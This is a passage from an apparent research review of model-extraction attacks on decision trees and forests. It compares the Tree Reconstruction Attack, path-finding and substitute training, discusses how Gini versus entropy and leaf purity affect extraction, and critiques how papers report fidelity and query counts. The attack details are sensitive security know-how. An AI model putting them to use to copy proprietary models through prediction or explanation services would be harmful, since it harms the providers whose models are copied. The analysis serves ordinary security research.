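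Khouna and colleagues compared their Tree Reconstruction Attack with two earlier attacks that train a substitute on queries and their counterfactuals. Given 3,000 queries, the substitutes for the COMPAS forests reached a fidelity of 98 to 100 per cent on test data. That budget was fixed in advance, so the result does not show that substitute training needs 20 times as many queries as the Tree Reconstruction Attack. Stronger evidence for the Tree Reconstruction Attack is its higher fidelity at every query budget they plotted, for both single trees and forests. It can also prove that its copy is exact, whereas a substitute that agrees with the target on every tested input may still be wrong elsewhere.

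Substitute trees and forests copied target trees and forests better than substitute neural networks did, presumably because their boundaries, like the target's, run parallel to the axes. Knowing the target's settings, such as its maximum depth, didn't help. Nearest counterfactuals were usually less useful for training than approximate ones, which are more varied, so the extra precision helps only an attacker whose method uses it.

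On single trees, the Tree Reconstruction Attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with the most features (41 and 43 after encoding). This is consistent with the worst-case formula, in which the number of queries grows fastest with the number of features.

### Where the splitting criterion enters

An attacker can use the same bisection search to find a decision tree's thresholds whether the tree was trained with Gini impurity or entropy. The choice of criterion doesn't change the meaning of the tree's output either, because a leaf returns its class proportions under both.

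The choice between Gini and entropy can affect extraction only by changing the structure of the tree. None of the four extraction papers compares the two, so we can only infer the likely effects.

The splitting criterion affects extraction most directly through tree size. If one criterion produces twice as many leaves as another, the query bound for path-finding quadruples. But neither criterion consistently gave smaller trees in the CART-ELC experiments, which used more complex splits, so there is little reason to expect that either produces trees that take fewer queries to extract in general. A limit on depth probably matters more, because each extra level can double the number of leaves.

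The difficulty of the Tree Reconstruction Attack depends more on the number of distinct thresholds and their spread across features than on the number of leaves. A criterion that repeatedly split on the same few features would make the tree easier to copy. Robust splitting criteria might do this on some datasets, since they reject thresholds in narrow gaps and may leave only a few features worth splitting on. A tree that resists adversarial examples could therefore be easier to extract.

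The purity of the leaves affects path-finding. If a developer grows a two-class tree until every leaf is pure, a service that returns class proportions can give only two different replies, however many leaves the tree has. The confidences then add nothing to the labels. Impure leaves are more likely to have different proportions, which identify them. BigML calculates its confidences from a statistical interval, which normally also depends on the number of examples in the leaf, so its pure leaves may still be distinguishable.

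The criterion that produces more pure leaves would hide more of the tree, but the evidence is mixed on which criterion that is. The effect disappears in fully grown trees, where nearly every leaf is pure under both criteria.

An experimenter could test these inferences fairly easily by growing trees on the same data with each criterion, first with the same depth limit and then with the same number of leaves, and counting the queries needed to copy each tree exactly. If the difference in queries disappeared when the trees had the same number of leaves, tree size would explain it.

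### Comparing extraction results

A copy's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. In *SoK*, a review of 25 privacy and extraction attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out that a copy can have high fidelity on test data and still miss branches of a tree that no test example reaches. They prefer that fidelity also be measured on uniformly sampled inputs when a paper claims to have recovered the whole function, as Khouna and colleagues did.

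Testing on uniform inputs can also overstate how well an attacker's copy predicts the target's decisions on real data. Path-finding's copy of the spam tree agreed with the target on 100 per cent of uniform inputs but only 87.20 per cent of test emails. The tree was up to 29 splits deep. If every split halved the remaining box, a leaf at that depth would fill about one part in 537 million of the input space, and the 10,000 uniform inputs would almost certainly miss it. Real emails could still land there often, because trees tend to split most finely where the training examples are densest.

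Query counts are just as hard to compare, even for the same attack. The table shows how many queries three papers report that path-finding needed to copy similar regression trees perfectly.

| What the tree predicts | Paper | Leaves | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical charges | Tramèr and colleagues | 49 | 5,966 |
| Medical charges | Wang and colleagues | 50 | 2,541 |
| Bitcoin price | Tramèr and colleagues | 155 | 31,956 |
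| Bitcoin price | Wang and colleagues | 147 | 11,460 |
| Energy use of appliances | Wang and colleagues | 158 | 10,342 |
| Energy use of appliances | Sander and colleagues | 158 | 28,088 |

The two appliance trees also have the same depth and use the same number of features, yet one took 2.7 times as many queries as the other. Wang and colleagues searched for thresholds to a precision of 0.001, while Sander and colleagues tried several precisions and reported the run with the best fidelity. This difference may explain part of the gap. A new attack might therefore use half as many queries as another paper reported for an older attack without being any better.

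Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank extraction methods across papers because the studies also differ in the precision of the target model's replies, the attacker's own data, the type of substitute model and how the attacker chooses queries. They recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing attacks at the same fidelity.

They also ask authors to state what counts as a query, since a service may evaluate its model many times to produce one explanation. A path-finding query sends one input through the tree, whereas a query in the Tree Reconstruction Attack makes the service solve an optimisation problem over the whole model. The Tree Reconstruction Attack needs fewer queries, but each may take more computation, so it could cost the attacker more if the provider charged by computing time.
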